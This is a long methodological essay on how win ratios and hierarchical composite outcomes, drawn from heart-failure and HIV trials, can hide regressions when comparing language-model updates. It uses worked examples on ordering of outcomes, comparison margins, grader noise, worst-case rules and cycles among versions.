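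Few ties have the opposite effect. ATTRibute-CM tested acoramidis, a drug for the same protein-deposit disease as tafamidis, in 632 people. The hierarchy was death, hospitalizations for cardiovascular causes, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and the distance a patient could walk in six minutes. The win ratio was 1.8, and 16.3 of the 27.8 points of net benefit came from the blood marker. Patients on the drug also did about 40 metres better on the walking test than those on placebo, but this barely showed in the win ratio because few pairs were still tied at the last tier. A decline of the same size would have barely shown either.

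RELIEVE-HF compared a small device that lets blood flow between the heart's upper chambers with a sham procedure in 508 people with heart failure. The hierarchy covered death, heart transplant or an implanted pump, hospitalizations, outpatient treatment for worsening heart failure, and the questionnaire. The overall win ratio was 0.89, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.09, which suggests that the device did little. But this overall result hid sharp differences by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The event counts below give the device first and the sham procedure second.

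| | Ejection fraction 40% or less | Ejection fraction above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 101 and 106 | 149 and 153 |
| Deaths | 13 and 20 | 22 and 7 |
| Hospitalizations for heart failure | 41 and 78 | 87 and 47 |
| All clinical events | 76 and 134 | 143 and 88 |
| Net benefit (points) | +8.9 | −16.5 |
| Win ratio (95% interval) | 1.21 (0.87 to 1.67) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.92) |

(The review's text gives a win ratio of 1.40 for the first group, but its wins and losses produce 1.21.) The two groups together had 219 clinical events with the device and 222 without it, because the benefit in one group almost exactly cancelled the harm in the other. Pocock and colleagues advise caution about subgroup findings, but conclude that a single win ratio was badly suited to this trial. Only splitting the patients revealed the problem. A full breakdown by tier would not have, because within each group the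 tiers for the most important events favoured the same arm.

A model's test set can hide a regression in the same way. Suppose 90% of the prompts are everyday requests, 10% are medical, and the old version fails 20% of each. If the new version fails 15% of the everyday prompts and 40% of the medical ones, its overall failure rate is 17.5%. On task failure alone, the win ratio is 1.18 and the net benefit is +2.5 points, even though the medical failure rate has doubled. Matching the answers by prompt solved other problems with the unmatched comparison, but here it gives the same two numbers.

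### Why ranking outcomes does not rank groups

The statistician Thomas Lumley identifies the underlying difficulty in notstatschat's *Ordinal outcomes*, a blog post about DOOR. Most people would agree that one death is worse than one non-fatal heart attack, and that one heart attack is worse than one angioplasty, a procedure to widen a blocked artery, but they could still disagree about whether one death is worse than two heart attacks, or two angioplasties. The ranking is enough to compare two people, but comparing two groups also requires a judgement about how many milder events outweigh a worse one, and that judgement is built into the ranking method without anyone having decided it.

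In an invented example, the old version of a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers and is never overlong. The new version never gives dangerous advice but is overlong in 2% of answers. Dangerous advice is tier 1 and length is tier 2. The new version wins 1% of pairs on dangerous advice and loses 1.98% on length, so the old version wins overall despite its dangerous advice. If the new version were overlong in only 1% of answers, it would win by 0.01 percentage points. In effect, the method counts a dangerous answer as worse than one overlong answer but better than two.

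Lumley thinks some composites still work. If a treatment affects all the outcomes about equally, the ranked comparison behaves well. If it improves all of them by different amounts, the overall result at least favours the treatment. For yes-or-no tiers, this follows from the formula, since no weight can be negative and the sum can't be unfavourable unless some tier got worse. The problem arises when a treatment increases both benefit and harm.

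People build composites either because they expect the outcomes to move together and want to detect the common effect with fewer patients, or because they expect the outcomes to conflict and want to weigh them against one another. Lumley considers DOOR excellent for detecting a common effect but problematic for weighing a conflict. A developer deciding on a model update usually faces a conflict. In the GPT-6 Luna update, for example, OpenAI wanted shorter and less flattering answers, but factual errors increased.

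DOOR's categories let investigators judge combinations of outcomes, but only within one patient. Similarly, a developer can decide in advance that an answer with two minor faults is worse than an answer with one moderate fault. The categories still don't determine how many answers with minor faults are as bad as one answer with a severe fault. Partial credit does, through scores that anyone can dispute.

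An unranked composite can be more misleading than a ranked one. Wang and colleagues give a toy example with two desirable responses, A and B. All eight patients on the drug have only response A. Of the eight on placebo, four have both responses and four have neither. Counting anyone with A or B as a success gives the drug 100% and the placebo 50%. A ranked comparison with A first gives 32 wins and 32 losses, a win ratio of exactly 1. That is a fairer summary, but a reader who saw only the win ratio would still not know that the drug had eliminated response B.

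### The argument among cardiologists

Besides complaining about ties, Ajufo and colleagues object that the win ratio weights each level of the hierarchy equally. According to slides from Lokhnygina's invited session for the Society for Clinical Trials, every win counts the same whichever outcome decides it, so one outcome can still dominate the result. The slides give the example of HEART-FID, a heart-failure trial in which the six-minute walking test decided most of the wins and losses.

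"Equally" is not quite right, as the formula shows. Each decided pair counts the same, but the tiers carry different weights because each can decide only the pairs that are tied on every tier above it. The practical complaint still holds, because an outcome that the investigators ranked last can account for most of the result, as weight loss did in DAPA-MI.

Butler, Stockbridge and Packer (2024) called the win ratio "seductive but potentially misleading" in the title of an article in *Circulation*. Pocock and colleagues cite that article and Ajufo's for the concern about ties, which they think is answered if investigators also report the net benefit. Pocock introduced the win ratio, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he and his colleagues used a tier-by-tier breakdown of the net benefit to criticize TRILUMINATE and DAPA-MI. They also say that a win ratio should be interpreted cautiously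 when it is used after a trial has failed on its main measure. One example is SPYRAL HTN-ON MED, a trial of a procedure for high blood pressure. Its main result was a non-significant difference of 1.9 mmHg, but a later ranked analysis of blood pressure and medication gave a win ratio of 1.50 (p = 0.005).

In a summary for doctors of Butler's article and a paper on critical-care trials, Clay Smith gives stricter advice. He tells readers to be wary when many pairs tie, to check that they agree with the order of the outcomes, and to reject any paper that applied the win ratio after the fact.

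The dispute continued in April 2025, when the *European Journal of Heart Failure* published two consecutive short articles. Davison, Cotter and Koch titled theirs *Hierarchical composite outcomes are here to stay, despite the limitations of the win ratio*. Packer and Butler asked in their title whether the use of the win ratio in heart-failure trials was a matter of "academic desperation or investigator decadence". Regulators have been more accepting. Thomsen and colleagues point to US approvals of tafamidis and acoramidis after trials with hierarchical outcomes, though they note that the tafamidis case mentions only the p-value from the Finkelstein-Schoenfeld test, not a win ratio.

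The title of Davison and colleagues' paper separates the hierarchy from the ratio, and one can be kept without the other. Replacing the ratio would not help reveal a hidden regression, though, because the other three summaries also favoured the example update.

Pocock and colleagues have a better defence for trials in which the top tier decides many pairs. If a treatment has no effect on deaths and helps only with lesser events, they argue, the win ratio will rightly show a smaller effect than a conventional analysis. EMPEROR-Reduced, another trial of empagliflozin in heart failure, gives this some support, with a test statistic of 3.99 for a win ratio that put cardiovascular death first and 4.41 for the conventional analysis. But this safeguard depends on deaths being common enough to decide many pairs. In DAPA-MI deaths were rare, and a benefit confined to the lower tiers produced a highly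 significant win ratio, while the conventional analysis of the original outcome showed no significant benefit.

Reporting every tier works in medicine because someone reads the tiers. Pocock and colleagues could dispute the conclusion of DAPA-MI because its results included each tier. If a developer's release process only compares one number with a threshold, nobody has to look at the tiers, so reporting them is a much weaker reply to the critics, though it is still the best one. Thomsen and colleagues go further and recommend against combining outcomes of vastly different severity, as a hierarchy that runs from dangerous advice to overlong answers does.

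### Averages that improve while answers get worse

Evaluations of language models can hide losses even before anyone combines several dimensions. Sheng and Lu study negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the updated one gets wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, the old model answered "blue whale", the expected answer, and the new one answered "howler monkey". They found that negative flips are not limited to questions that the old model answered with low confidence, so a developer cannot find them all by checking only those. They tested fairly small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

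The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. On a single yes-or-no dimension, with one fixed answer per prompt from each version, negative flips are the losses in a matched comparison. The net benefit depends only on the difference between wins and losses, so it conceals how many there were. Suppose correct answers rise from 80% to 85%:

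| Negative flip rate | Wins | Losses | Win ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | infinite | +5 points |
| 5% | 9% | 4% | 2.25 | +5 points |
| 12.5% | 15% | 10% | 1.50 | +5 points |

In the last row, one prompt in ten gets a worse answer than before. The matched win ratio differs between the rows, which is a point in its favour, but all three verdicts support release.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found such losses in commercial and open models. They gave successive versions of four model families the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than version 3.1, rising from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of passages and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but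 it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Llama 3.1 also agreed with the human assessors more often than Llama 3, rising from 23.0% to 35.9% on the first set and from 23.8% to 40.7% on the second, but it misgraded 6.7% of the passages that Llama 3 had graded correctly.

Whether the average rose or fell could also depend on the instructions. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement on the first set fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a simple grading prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a detailed set of questions. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that agreement varied by less than 0.1 points, so variation between runs does not explain changes this large.

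Sometimes the average improves while another quality gets worse. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) tested small text classifiers, which are much simpler than chat models, before and after ordinary kinds of update. They changed each text in ways that should not affect its label, such as adding spaces or a typo, and checked whether the classifier still gave the same label. They used only texts that both versions had originally classified correctly, so that a version could not fail merely by being less accurate. They flagged 16 regressions across 81 comparisons and judged 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

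The clearest case was a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 texts that both versions classified correctly, the share that kept the same label when spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

This classifier would pass comfortably if accuracy were ranked first and stability second. If the two were independent, and the fall in stability applied to all texts, about 48% of pairs would tie on accuracy, so the 24-point fall in stability would subtract only about 12 points from the net benefit. Accuracy would add 26 points, for a net benefit of about +14. The large gain in accuracy would hide the loss of stability both by outweighing it and by deciding more than half the pairs before stability was compared.

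## How the order, the margins and the noise change the result

In the invented update, task failure ranked above sycophancy, and the new version had a net benefit of +2.4 points. Another developer could reasonably rank sycophancy higher, arguing that users notice a failed task but may act on a flattering answer. The table keeps severe harm first and swaps the other two tiers. The answers are the same under both orders, and only the weights change. A tier's weight is the share of pairs that tied on every higher tier.

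| | Fall in failure rate (points) | Contribution if task failure is second | Contribution if sycophancy is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | +1.0 | +1.0 (weight 1.000) | +1.0 (weight 1.000) |
| Task failure | +5.0 | +4.9 (weight 0.970) | +4.2 (weight 0.835) |
| Sycophancy | −5.0 | −3.4 (weight 0.689) | −4.9 (weight 0.970) |
| Net benefit | | +2.4 | +0.3 |

The win ratio falls from 1.13 to 1.02 when sycophancy is ranked second instead of task failure. The whole change comes from the roughly 2% of pairs in which the two dimensions favour different answers. In 1.6% of pairs, the new answer did the task but was sycophantic, while the old one failed but was not sycophantic. These pairs change from wins to losses. In another 0.5%, the old answer was the sycophantic one that did the task, and these change from losses to wins.

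With 4,000 answers from each version, the 95% confidence interval for the net benefit runs from +0.5 to +4.3 points in the first order and from −1.6 to +2.2 in the second. The same answers could therefore lead one developer to report a statistically significant improvement and the other to report no clear difference. In the second order, the net benefit reaches zero when 10.3% of answers are sycophantic, compared with about 13.5% in the first. Across all six possible orders of the three dimensions, the net benefit ranges from −0.1 to +2.4 points.

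The order matters this much because the update improved two dimensions and worsened a third. Pocock et al. say that the win ratio works best when the treatment effect has the same direction at every level.

Partial credit replaces the argument about order with one about costs. Suppose every answer starts with 100 points and loses 100 for severe harm, $F$ for task failure and $S$ for sycophancy, and that the deductions add up. The new version's average score then differs from the old one's by

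$$0.01\times100+0.05F-0.05S=1+0.05\,(F-S)$$

The verdict turns negative once sycophancy costs over 20 points more than task failure. If both cost 25 points, the update gains 1 point on average. If failure costs 10 and sycophancy 40, the update loses half a point on average, although it still wins slightly under the hierarchy that ranks sycophancy second. Unlike the tie weights, this average doesn't depend on whether the faults occur together.

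### Trials with a disputable hierarchy

Pocock and colleagues report that the investigators of ATTRibute-CM, the trial of acoramidis, "twice changed their mind" about which hierarchy to use. The final hierarchy placed a blood marker and walking distance below death and hospitalization, and it gave a win ratio of 1.8. Death and hospitalization alone would have given 1.5, and adding only walking distance to those two would have given 1.4.

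The trial's main paper, *Efficacy and Safety of Acoramidis in Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, reports that death and hospitalization decided 58% of pairs. A win ratio of 1.5 among those pairs is a net benefit of about 11.6 percentage points. The drug won 23.3% of all pairs on the blood marker and lost 7.0%, which more than doubled the net benefit. The drug came out ahead under all three hierarchies, so the choice of hierarchy changed the size of the result but not its direction.

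Reordering the outcomes can also reverse the result. Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, reanalysed part of ACTG 175, an HIV trial. They compared 524 patients on two drugs, zidovudine and zalcitabine, with 532 on zidovudine alone, using the change in CD4 and CD8 immune cell counts after 20 weeks and treating larger increases as better for both. The average CD4 count rose by 19.3 cells per cubic millimetre on two drugs and fell by 17.1 on one. The average CD8 count fell by 82.5 on two drugs and by 59.0 on one.

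With CD4 first, the net benefit of the two-drug treatment was between 9.1 and 15.6 points, depending on the comparison margin, and was statistically significant at every margin. With CD8 first, it was between −1.9 and −3.9 points. Li and colleagues call this an exploratory illustration. Doctors rely mainly on the CD4 count to judge how far HIV has damaged the immune system, so few would defend putting CD8 first. Two behaviour dimensions of a language model may have no such accepted ranking.

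Adding a tier can have the same effect as reordering. *Win Ratio Analysis for Composite Outcomes in Observational Cardiovascular Studies* (Trujillo, 2026) compares groups of people, rather than treatments, in a long-running US study of heart disease. With cardiovascular death first and non-fatal cardiovascular disease second, the win ratio for Black compared with White participants was 0.85 (interval 0.74 to 0.98), meaning worse outcomes for Black participants. With a longer list of five kinds of event, it was 0.95, and the difference was not significant. Trujillo then added a sixth tier, the amount of calcium in the coronary arteries at the start of the study, and the win ratio became 1.20 (interval 1.11 to 1.30). Black participants had died of cardiovascular disease more often, but 56% of them had no coronary calcium, compared with 43% of White participants. Most pairs had no events to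 separate them, so the calcium score decided the comparison.

### Comparison margins

EMPULSE, the trial of empagliflozin in acute heart failure, used a margin of 5 points on the symptom questionnaire in its bottom tier. A smaller difference between two patients counted as a tie, so that a win would mean one patient was doing noticeably better than the other. Pocock et al. repeated the analysis with other margins. Their figures differ slightly from those for all pairs together because they come from the trial's planned analysis, which compared patients within each of two types of heart failure.

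| Difference needed to win | Wins on questionnaire | Losses on questionnaire | Pairs still tied | Win ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 38.9% | 30.4% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 0.0051 |
| 2 points | 38.2% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 1.34 | 0.0050 |
| 5 points | 35.9% | 27.5% | 6.4% | 1.36 | 0.0054 |
| 10 points | 32.4% | 24.1% | 13.3% | 1.39 | 0.0050 |
| 15 points | 28.8% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 1.42 | 0.0046 |
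| Questionnaire left out | | | 69.5% | 1.50 | 0.055 |

The margin barely changed the strength of the evidence. Pairs whose scores differed by less than 15 points split almost evenly between wins (10.1% of all pairs) and losses (9.7%), so turning them into ties removed about as many wins as losses. The win ratio rose because it leaves ties out, and it was highest in the last row, where the evidence was weakest.

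Pocock et al. conclude that trials do not statistically need a margin, since rank-based tests ordinarily count any difference, and they cite simulations in which a large margin reduced a trial's power. They call the 5-point figure "somewhat arbitrary" and say it would be interesting to test other trials in the same way. Missing data mattered more than the margin. Some patients had no questionnaire score, and the investigators had filled the gaps with statistical estimates. When Pocock et al. counted the affected pairs as ties, the win ratio rose from 1.36 to 1.43 and the p-value fell from 0.0054 to 0.0018. A developer faces the same choice between estimating and counting a tie when a grader fails to return a usable grade.

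EMPULSE is a favourable case because the margin applied only to the last tier, so any pairs it tied had no later tier to go to. A margin on a higher tier determines how many pairs reach the outcomes below it. Li and colleagues simulated a trial with 250 patients per arm and a treatment that greatly reduced hospital stays but worsened quality of life. Death came first in every analysis and decided 23.6% of pairs. The margins are in standardized units.

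| Second tier | Quality-of-life margin | Pairs decided by hospital stays | Pairs decided by quality of life | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 0.25 | 32.0% | 39.1% | +7.7 |
| Hospital stays | 0.75 | 32.0% | 28.8% | +8.7 |
| Hospital stays | 1.25 | 32.0% | 19.8% | +10.0 |
| Quality of life | 0.25 | 4.0% | 67.1% | −8.7 |
| Quality of life | 0.75 | 11.7% | 49.1% | −3.9 |
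| Quality of life | 1.25 | 18.4% | 33.4% | +1.2 |

When quality of life is ranked second, changing the margin alone changes the sign of the result. At the smallest margin, quality of life decides two-thirds of all pairs, which leaves only 4% for hospital stays, where the treatment does well.

For a model update, a margin can stop a numerical score at the top of the hierarchy from making the outcomes below it irrelevant. In the earlier example, quality ranked above severe harm, and the new version won 55% of pairs on quality, so no amount of harm could change the verdict. Suppose the quality score has a standard deviation of 10 points in each version and the new version averages 1.8 points more, which produces that 55%. Suppose also that harm is independent of quality and affects 1% of the old answers. With a margin of 10 points, the verdict turns against the update when harm in the new version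 reaches about 16%. The limit falls to about 5.5% with a margin of 20 points and about 2% with 30. The choice of margin therefore also determines how much harm a small gain in quality can outweigh.

Some investigators plan for this uncertainty. *Part B Statistical Analysis Plan (ATTRibute-CM)* (2022) lists an additional analysis with different margins for the blood marker.

### Spread and grading noise

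A win ratio depends on how much the scores vary as well as on how far apart the averages are. Suppose that scores in the new and old arms follow normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, and that higher is better. The chance that a random new score beats a random old one is

$$\theta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)\qquad\text{win ratio}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

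where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Thomsen and colleagues use a difference in means of 1 as an example. If both standard deviations are 1, the win ratio is 3.17, and if both are 2, it is 1.76. The average patient gains the same amount in each case. As the standard deviations grow, the win ratio approaches 1 whatever the gain. As they shrink towards zero, it grows without limit.

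Part of the spread can be measurement error. Thomsen and colleagues consider a two-year trial of a kidney drug that slows the average yearly loss of kidney function from 3 units to 2, with a standard deviation of 3 between patients. If investigators knew each patient's true rate of loss, the win ratio would be about 1.46. But they have to estimate that rate from imperfect blood tests, which makes the win ratio about 9% too low with tests every three months and about 13% too low with a single test at each end of the trial.

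A noisy grader also pulls a model evaluation's win ratio toward 1. If answers have a true standard deviation of 1 and the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7, the observed standard deviation is 2, and a win ratio of 3.17 becomes 1.76. Averaging four independent grades for each answer would bring it back up to about 2.4, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Noise also makes it difficult to compare win ratios from two evaluations, because a higher figure may only mean that the second grader was more consistent.

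Noise in yes-or-no grades can make an update look better. Suppose the grader catches 80% of the answers with a fault and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. A true 5-point rise in the fault rate then appears as a 3.5-point rise, because the observed change is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the real one. False alarms also break ties at random, so fewer pairs reach the tiers below. The table gives the net benefit of the invented update when the grader makes these errors on only one dimension, at the same rates for both versions.

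| Grader's errors | Harm, failure, sycophancy | Harm, sycophancy, failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| On sycophancy only | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| On task failure only | +1.2 | −0.9 |

Grading errors on sycophancy raise the net benefit by about a point, whichever outcome is ranked first, because they make the regression look smaller, while errors on task failure make the improvement look smaller. Sycophancy is arguably harder to judge than task failure, and if so, grading noise would tend to favour this update. A developer can estimate the effect by having people check a sample of the grades on each dimension.

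### The worst case over all acceptable rules

Investigators often agree on part of a hierarchy and disagree about the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that they list every combination of order and margins they would accept, before seeing results by arm, and judge the treatment on the least favourable one. Each combination is a comparison rule. If death always comes first, two other outcomes can follow in either order, and one of them has three possible margins, there are six rules. Write $\text{NB}_r$ for the true net benefit under rule $r$. The quantity of interest is

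$$\text{NB}_{\min}=\min_r \text{NB}_r$$

If this is above zero, the treatment wins more pairs than it loses under every rule on the list.

To test whether it is, investigators calculate the net benefit and its standard error $s_r$ for each rule in the usual way. They then find the lower confidence limit for each rule and take the lowest:

$$L=\min_r\left(\widehat{\text{NB}}_r-1.96\,s_r\right)$$

The hat marks an estimate from the data. With 1.96, $L$ is a one-sided 97.5% bound, so in large samples the true worst case lies above it at least 97.5% of the time. If $L$ is above zero, the investigators can claim a benefit under every rule. The p-value for that claim is the largest of the separate p-values.

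Testing several things at once normally calls for a stricter threshold, but the claim that the treatment is beneficial under every rule does not need one, because every test must succeed. If the claim is false, the treatment has no benefit under at least one rule, and the test for that rule has at most a 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that all the tests succeed cannot be higher. However, reporting only the confidence interval for the rule with the smallest estimate would be wrong. When several rules have nearly the same true effect, chance determines which estimate is lowest, and that estimate tends to be too low.

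Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials for each of several treatments, with 150 or 300 patients per arm, and applied the six rules above. The table compares the worst-case test with an ordinary test of one rule that ranked hospital stays above quality of life, with a margin of 0.75. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the test detected a benefit, with the result for 150 patients per arm first.

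| Simulated treatment | True worst case (points) | One chosen rule | Worst-case test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0 | 2.7%, 2.6% | 0.8%, 0.6% |
| Good under all rules but one | −0.2 | 22.7%, 40.8% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| Weak benefit under every rule | +6.5 | 21.5%, 37.6% | 9.7%, 19.3% |
| Strong benefit under every rule | +15.1 | 72.9%, 95.2% | 61.9%, 92.0% |
| Sign depends on the order | −12.0 | 19.7%, 37.4% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
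| Sign depends on the margin | −5.1 | 2.1%, 2.2% | 0.2%, 0.1% |

When the sign depended on the order, 20% of the smaller trials and 37% of the larger ones showed a benefit under the chosen rule, although the worst-case net benefit was −12 points. These were not false positives, because the treatment did have a benefit under that rule, but they would mislead a reader who did not know that an equally acceptable rule favoured the control. The stricter test succeeded about half as often as the ordinary test in the row for a weak benefit.

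If any margin within a range is acceptable, checking a few values may not be enough. In another simulated example, net benefit was at least +1.6 points at margins of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, but fell to −1.1 at about 0.65. The estimate can change only when the margin passes an observed difference between two patients, so for one margin a computer can check every relevant value. With several margins, the calculation becomes demanding.

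In the ACTG 175 example, the worst case over both orders and three margins was −3.9 points, with a lower bound of −10.8, so the trial does not support a claim of benefit under every rule. The invented update also fails this test if severe harm must come first and the other two dimensions can follow in either order. With 4,000 answers from each version, the estimate is +0.3 and the lower bound is −1.6. The developer would need about 140,000 answers from each version for a 50% chance of a positive lower bound.

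The method can still hide a regression. In the earlier variation where severe harm tripled, the net benefit was +0.6 with task failure second and is +0.2 with sycophancy second, so even the worst case is favourable. Grading errors can also raise the worst case. In the invented update, noisy grading of sycophancy would raise it from +0.3 to +1.2. The result depends too on who draws up the list of orders, since leaving out one unfavourable order could turn a failure into a success.

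### Averaging orders and softening the hierarchy

Another approach, which Li and colleagues call rotation win statistics, averages the results over the possible orders of outcomes that have equal priority. They object that net benefits of +8 and −2 points under two reasonable hierarchies average to +3, although the second hierarchy favours the control. The average for the invented update is +1.4 points. With two outcomes, averaging gives the same result as counting a conflicting pair as a tie, because the pair is a win in one order and a loss in the other.

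Whether to use the average or the worst case across the possible orders depends on why the order is unsettled. If a team thinks that failing a task is as bad as flattering a user, the average describes its opinion and the worst case is needlessly harsh. If half the team thinks flattery is much worse and the other half disagrees, the average doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

A third approach loosens the strict order. Mou, Kyriakides and colleagues (2025), in *Win Ratio with Multiple Thresholds for Composite Endpoints*, were concerned that comparisons on death can hide a real effect on hospitalization when few pairs tie on death. Their rule compares each pair in up to four stages:

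1. Compare survival, counting only a large difference.
2. If that doesn't decide the pair, compare the time to hospitalization, again counting only a large difference.
3. If the pair is still undecided, count any difference in survival.
4. Finally, count any difference in the time to hospitalization.

Under the usual win ratio, a patient who lives three days longer beats one who stayed out of hospital for an extra year. With a 30-day margin at the first stage and a six-month margin at the second, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins. The last two stages have no margin, so the method leaves no more ties than the standard one. But Mou and colleagues point out that margins can reverse the hierarchy, since an infinitely large margin at the first stage and none at the second puts hospitalization strictly above death. When investigators have no clinical basis for a margin, they can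 set one from the spread of differences among all patients, pooled across both arms.

Li (2026), in *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, a working paper, replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. If two patients differ by $d$ on the first outcome, the second outcome receives a weight such as

$$w=e^{-d^2/(2\tau^2)}$$

and the first receives $1-w$. The second outcome decides everything when $d=0$. It has 61% of the weight when the difference equals $\tau$, and 14% when it is twice that. A small $\tau$ therefore gives nearly the strict hierarchy. In Li's simulations, loosening the hierarchy made a trial more likely to detect a treatment that worked mainly on the lower outcome, but could make it less likely to detect one that worked mainly on the top outcome. For a model update, that second result is the more worrying, because a developer would put the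 most dangerous behaviour at the top.

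## What happens over a series of updates

Developers usually compare each new version with the one it replaces. If version 2 beats version 1 and version 3 beats version 2, version 3 should also beat version 1, but with the win ratio it may not. Even when it does, a large regression can build up over a series of updates that each beat the version before.

### Versions that beat one another in a circle

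Thomsen and colleagues show this with three treatments that have three outcomes each, where higher numbers are better. Treatment A has outcomes of 2, 4 and 9, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7.

| Comparison | Pairs won | Wins | Losses | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| B against C | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
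| C against A | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

Suppose these are three versions of a model and C is in use. B beats C, so the developer releases B. A beats B and replaces it. Then C beats A, so the developer returns to C after three favourable verdicts. The average outcome is 5 for every version, so none of the updates improved it.

A larger test would not help. If each version gave its three scores equally often, 4,000 answers from each would put the net benefit of every step between about 8 and 14 percentage points. Matching answers by prompt would not help either. If the three outcomes in each list belong to the same three prompts in order, each version beats the next on two of the three prompts, for a win ratio of 2.

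Some kinds of outcome cannot produce a circle of wins, because a single number for each version decides every comparison. On a single yes-or-no dimension, the version with the lower failure rate always wins. On a single score that follows a normal distribution in every version, the version with the higher average always wins, however much the scores vary.

Adding a second tier removes that guarantee, even if both tiers are independent yes-or-no faults. In this invented example, task failure is tier 1 and sycophancy is tier 2:

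| | Task failure | Sycophancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0% | 95% | beats version 3 by 5 points |
| Version 2 | 25% | 60% | beats version 1 by 1.25 points |
| Version 3 | 50% | 5% | beats version 2 by 2.5 points |

The rates are extreme, but comparison margins can produce a cycle among three ordinary answers. Suppose quality is compared first, differences within a 5-point margin count as ties, and the shorter answer wins a tie. Three answers score 60, 64 and 68 on quality, and each is longer than the one before. The 60 beats the 64 on length, the 64 beats the 68 on length, and the 68 beats the 60 on quality.

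### How often real models form circles

The best evidence is for a related rule, pairwise majority, under which one model beats another if it is better on more criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to published test results. It doesn't rank the criteria by importance, and it compares the models' average scores instead of individual answers, so its results apply only indirectly to the win ratio.

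One of their examples is a set of logic questions on which three older models formed a circle:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

To see how common this is, Gordienko and colleagues used HELM MMLU, a collection of language models' results on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They chose 83 groups of three to nine models and ranked the models in each group by accuracy, running time and output length. Each group was ranked separately on every subject, giving 4,731 cases. The majority ranking was complete and consistent in 3,825 of them (81%). Many groups share models, so the cases are far from independent.

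The researchers ranked the same seven classifiers on each of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, treating each dataset as one case. They ranked by accuracy, training time and prediction time, and 40 of the rankings were consistent. These classifiers are much simpler than language models, and accuracy conflicts sharply with speed among them.

Conflict between the criteria appears to matter a great deal. When all three criteria on HELM MMLU were variants of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent. Consistency also depended on the number of models. Across all the sets of three criteria tested, rankings of three models were consistent 98% of the time and rankings of nine models 80% of the time. A developer with a long series of versions and conflicting criteria therefore has more reason to expect circles than one comparing three similar versions.

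Gordienko and colleagues identify three conditions, any one of which rules out circles under majority voting:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be placed along a line so that each criterion has one favourite position and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Within any set of three or more models, there is some group that every criterion ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest.
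- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two criteria disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two conditions also require an odd number of criteria. None of the conditions is necessary for a consistent ranking. At least one held in 3,081 of the HELM MMLU cases and in only 4 of the OpenML cases, and many of the other cases still had consistent rankings. A developer who only has to choose one version doesn't need a full ranking, just a version that beats every other. One model did so in 3,965 of the HELM MMLU cases and on 61 of the OpenML datasets.

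### Losses that add up without a circle

A series of updates can be consistent and still go wrong. Suppose a developer ranks task failure first and sycophancy second, the two faults are independent, and each of three updates cuts task failure by 5 percentage points and raises sycophancy by 5.

| Comparison | Task failure | Sycophancy | Weight of sycophancy | Net benefit (points) | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
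| Version 2 against 1 | 20% → 15% | 5% → 10% | 0.71 | +1.45 | 1.08 |
| Version 3 against 2 | 15% → 10% | 10% → 15% | 0.78 | +1.10 | 1.06 |
| Version 4 against 3 | 10% → 5% | 15% → 20% | 0.86 | +0.70 | 1.04 |
| Version 4 against 1 | 20% → 5% | 5% → 20% | 0.77 | +3.45 | 1.19 |

Every update wins, and version 4 also beats version 1, although sycophantic answers rose from one in twenty to one in five. Task failure fell by the same number of percentage points, and sycophancy, as the lower tier, always has less weight. Any equal trade of this kind therefore produces a win, however often the developer repeats it. Version 4 would still have beaten version 1 with a sycophancy rate of up to about 24%.

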